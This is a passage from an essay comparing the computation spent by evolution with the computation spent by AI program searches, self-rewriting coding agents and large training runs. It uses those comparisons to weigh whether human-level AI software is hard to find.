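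The winning program was typically four to six changes away from the starting program. Natural selection needed far more generations, but each mutation was small and undirected. A language model can rewrite a whole section at once using ideas it learned from human programmers, so the few steps in these runs don't show that good programs are easy to find without that knowledge.

### Agents that rewrite their own code

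AlphaEvolve improves other programs, but its own search procedure mostly stays the same. In 2003, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites any part of itself once it has proved the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces them with tests.

The system starts with one coding agent, a program that lets a language model read, edit and run code. The agent studies records of its test results, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code. The system keeps every new version that can still edit code, even if it scores lower, because a poor version may lead to a better one later.

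After 80 attempts, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks in SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, up from 20%. The score on another test, Polyglot, rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The Polyglot result may be better evidence, since SWE-bench tasks were probably in the language models' training data.

In principle, the agent could have rewritten itself as any Python program. But the search never changed the language model's weights or the rule for choosing which agents to modify. It found better editing tools and better ways to check answers, which improved how the agent used an existing language model.

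Later systems leave less of the procedure fixed. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by how well all of an agent's descendants perform. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes Hyperagents, which can also edit the procedure that modifies them and have improved in several fields. According to the same paper, nobody could build a practical self-rewriting system of this kind before there were powerful language models.

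### How much the searches started with

| Search | Candidates tried | What people supplied |
|---|---|---|
| AutoML-Zero | roughly 10^13 | Mathematical operations, a three-part structure and practice tasks |
| BFF soup | 5 million for the first self-replicator | A language in which short programs can copy themselves |
| AlphaEvolve | thousands | A trained language model, a starting program and usually an evaluator |
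| Darwin Gödel Machine | 80 | A trained language model, a working coding agent and two sets of tests |

The two searches that started with a language model needed far fewer candidates. The tasks are too different for an exact comparison, but much of the reduction must come from the language model, which had already taken a lot of computation to train. We can't tell from the table alone how hard it is to find capable software from scratch. We also need to look at how researchers produced the language models.

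### Training a network as a search

Every setting of a network's weights is a different program, so training a network is a search of program space. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion weights, which at 16 bits each have 2^(2.8 trillion) possible settings. Training needed to go through only about 94,000 of them, one for each update, because the gradient gives an adjustment for every weight at once.

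People chose the network's design, the training method and the text it was trained on. The search found the weights, which take up 350 gigabytes, far more than the training code people wrote. Networks have learned a great deal of human behaviour this way, despite the disputed theorem that learning it is intractable.

One of the largest published estimates for a training run is about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. The estimate is from the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence...* (September 2025). Cotra's total for evolution, 10^41 FLOP, is about 2 × 10^14 times as large.

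Models newer than Grok 4 have probably used more computation. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* gives a growth rate of 3.6 times a year for the computation in the largest training runs. If that rate continued after Grok 4, the largest run by October 2026 would use about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP, and Cotra's total for evolution would still be 40 trillion times larger. The size of the gap depends more on which total is used for evolution. With the other published estimates, the gap between Grok 4 and evolution ranges from about 10 to 33 orders of magnitude.

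How networks have improved is also evidence about the fitness landscape. Scaling laws are formulas that predict how a network's errors fall as it gets more computation and data. Alexander finds that they have mostly held since 2020, without the new kind of method that Yudkowsky expected. Steady improvement over several orders of magnitude suggests a slope rather than an isolated spike. But the slope may not lead all the way to human-level software, since hill-climbing can improve steadily towards a peak that is too low.

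### Are the results close to human level?

ARC-AGI-3 tests AI models on unfamiliar games without instructions, all of which people can solve. The best model scored 0.5% when the test came out in March 2026. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, September 2026) reports that OpenAI's newest flagship model scored 62.7% on the Foundation's Standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games. The model scored 99.9% with a harness that uses OpenAI's own tools for managing the model's context. Some of the ability to solve these games therefore depends on code outside the network's weights.

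AI systems have done less well at open-ended research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote those papers rejected both results.

Researchers disagree about whether such systems are near human level. Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin and two colleagues argued in *Nature* in February 2026 that current systems are already generally intelligent by the standards we apply to people, who also make mistakes and know little about most fields. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who co-wrote *Computational Life*, and the computer scientist Peter Norvig had made a similar claim in 2023.

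The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disputes that GPT-6 Astra has reached this level, as the newspaper Expansión reported in *AGI has arrived* (September 2026). Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, goes further and calls large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, as quoted in the magazine Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (September 2026).

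Part of the dispute is about definitions. Chen and Belkin set an easier standard than matching people at virtually all cognitive tasks, and the failures in research count against the stricter claim. But Sarma and colleagues note that experts with similar training often disagree about when human-level AI will arrive, even when they look at the same data.

If LeCun is right, the search has found impressive software but may have no path from there to human level. Scores keep rising quickly, even on tests designed to be hard for AI, which is some evidence against a nearby limit. But rising scores can be misleading. Sarma and colleagues point out that models often reach the top of leading benchmarks within two years, and that test questions leak into training data. Memorised answers are less likely to explain the rise on ARC-AGI-3, because the foundation does not publish the games it uses for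 its verified scores. Nobody yet knows whether progress on such games will carry over to long research projects.

### What the networks borrow from people

A language model learns to predict text that people wrote, so it learns from the output of brains that evolution had already produced. It also benefits from the discoveries recorded in that text.

We can roughly estimate how much thinking went into human culture. About 10^11 people have ever lived. If each person's brain performed 10^15 FLOP/s for 30 years (about 10^9 seconds), the total is about 10^35 FLOP, or about 200 million times the computation used to train Grok 4. If we also include the evolution of those brains, the whole history behind a language model took more computation than evolution alone, so the gap of 14 orders of magnitude disappears.

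Engineers can reply that they don't have to repeat any of this because the text already exists, and that a forecast of whether they can build human-level AI should include all the resources they have. This is a good reply if the question is only what engineers can achieve. It supports the view that human-level AI is feasible, even if engineers could never have found the software without human examples.

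The success of models trained on human text does not support the non-hardness premise, because engineers would have that text to train on even if evolution had produced human-level intelligence on only one planet in 10^1000.

### Success without human data

In 2017, David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind trained a Go program, AlphaGo Zero, without any human games. It started with random weights and the rules of Go, and played 4.9 million games against itself over three days. It then won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. During training, it rediscovered opening sequences that people had developed over centuries.

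Self-play works well partly because the opponent is always about equally strong. A beginner who played only against a champion would lose every game and learn little from the results. Against an equal opponent, either side may win, so each result helps show which moves worked. As the program improves, so does its opponent, so the search can keep finding small improvements that make a win more likely.

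AlphaGo Zero shows that a search can reach superhuman skill without copying people, so human data does not explain all of machine learning's success. But the rules of Go let a computer simulate every game perfectly and determine who won, and most human activities have no such rules. Researchers also designed the network and gave it a method for looking ahead through possible moves.

Programming and mathematics are partial exceptions, because a computer can check many of the answers. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), Andrew Zhao and colleagues had a language model set itself programming problems and learn from solving them. The model improved without further human examples, but it had already trained on human text.

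Among the searches that relied least on human knowledge, AutoML-Zero found a simple learning algorithm, the BFF soup produced self-replicators, and AlphaGo Zero mastered a single game, Go. Nobody has trained a system as broadly capable as today's language models without human data. This is only weak evidence that doing so would be very hard, because companies have little reason to try while useful human text is available.

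### The research behind a training run

The total computation attributed to evolution includes every animal whose line died out, but the figure for a training run leaves out the research that came before it. The research organisation Epoch estimated in 2025 that most of the computation OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into experiments and other work, not the final training of models it released.

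Hannun compares machine learning research to evolution. Some network designs and training methods persist from one paper or program to the next and change over time, much as inherited traits do. On this view, as in Byrnes's analogy, a training run corresponds to one lifetime of learning. If a brain performs 10^15 FLOP/s, it uses about 10^24 FLOP in 30 years. Grok 4's training took about 500 times that much, which would make machine learning look inefficient.

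A fairer comparison between engineers and evolution would include failed experiments and the researchers' own thinking. The table uses deliberately generous assumptions. The row for chips assumes that each chip runs nonstop at 10^15 FLOP/s, and the resulting total is probably more computation than all AI research has used so far.

| What is counted | Computation | Orders of magnitude below 10^41 FLOP |
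|---|---|---|
| Grok 4's training run | 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 14 |
| A million researchers' brains for 30 years | 10^30 FLOP | 11 |
| 20 million AI chips for ten years | 6 × 10^30 FLOP | 10 |
| The brains of everyone who has ever lived | 10^35 FLOP | 6 |

Counting the research narrows the gap, but closes it only if evolution's total is near the low end of the published estimates. The researchers' brains also evolved, but the engineering premise already assumes intelligent engineers.

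The gap would also shrink if human-level software needs much larger training runs than today's. A final run with 10,000 times as much computation as Grok 4 would need 5 × 10^30 FLOP, which is still ten orders of magnitude below Cotra's total.
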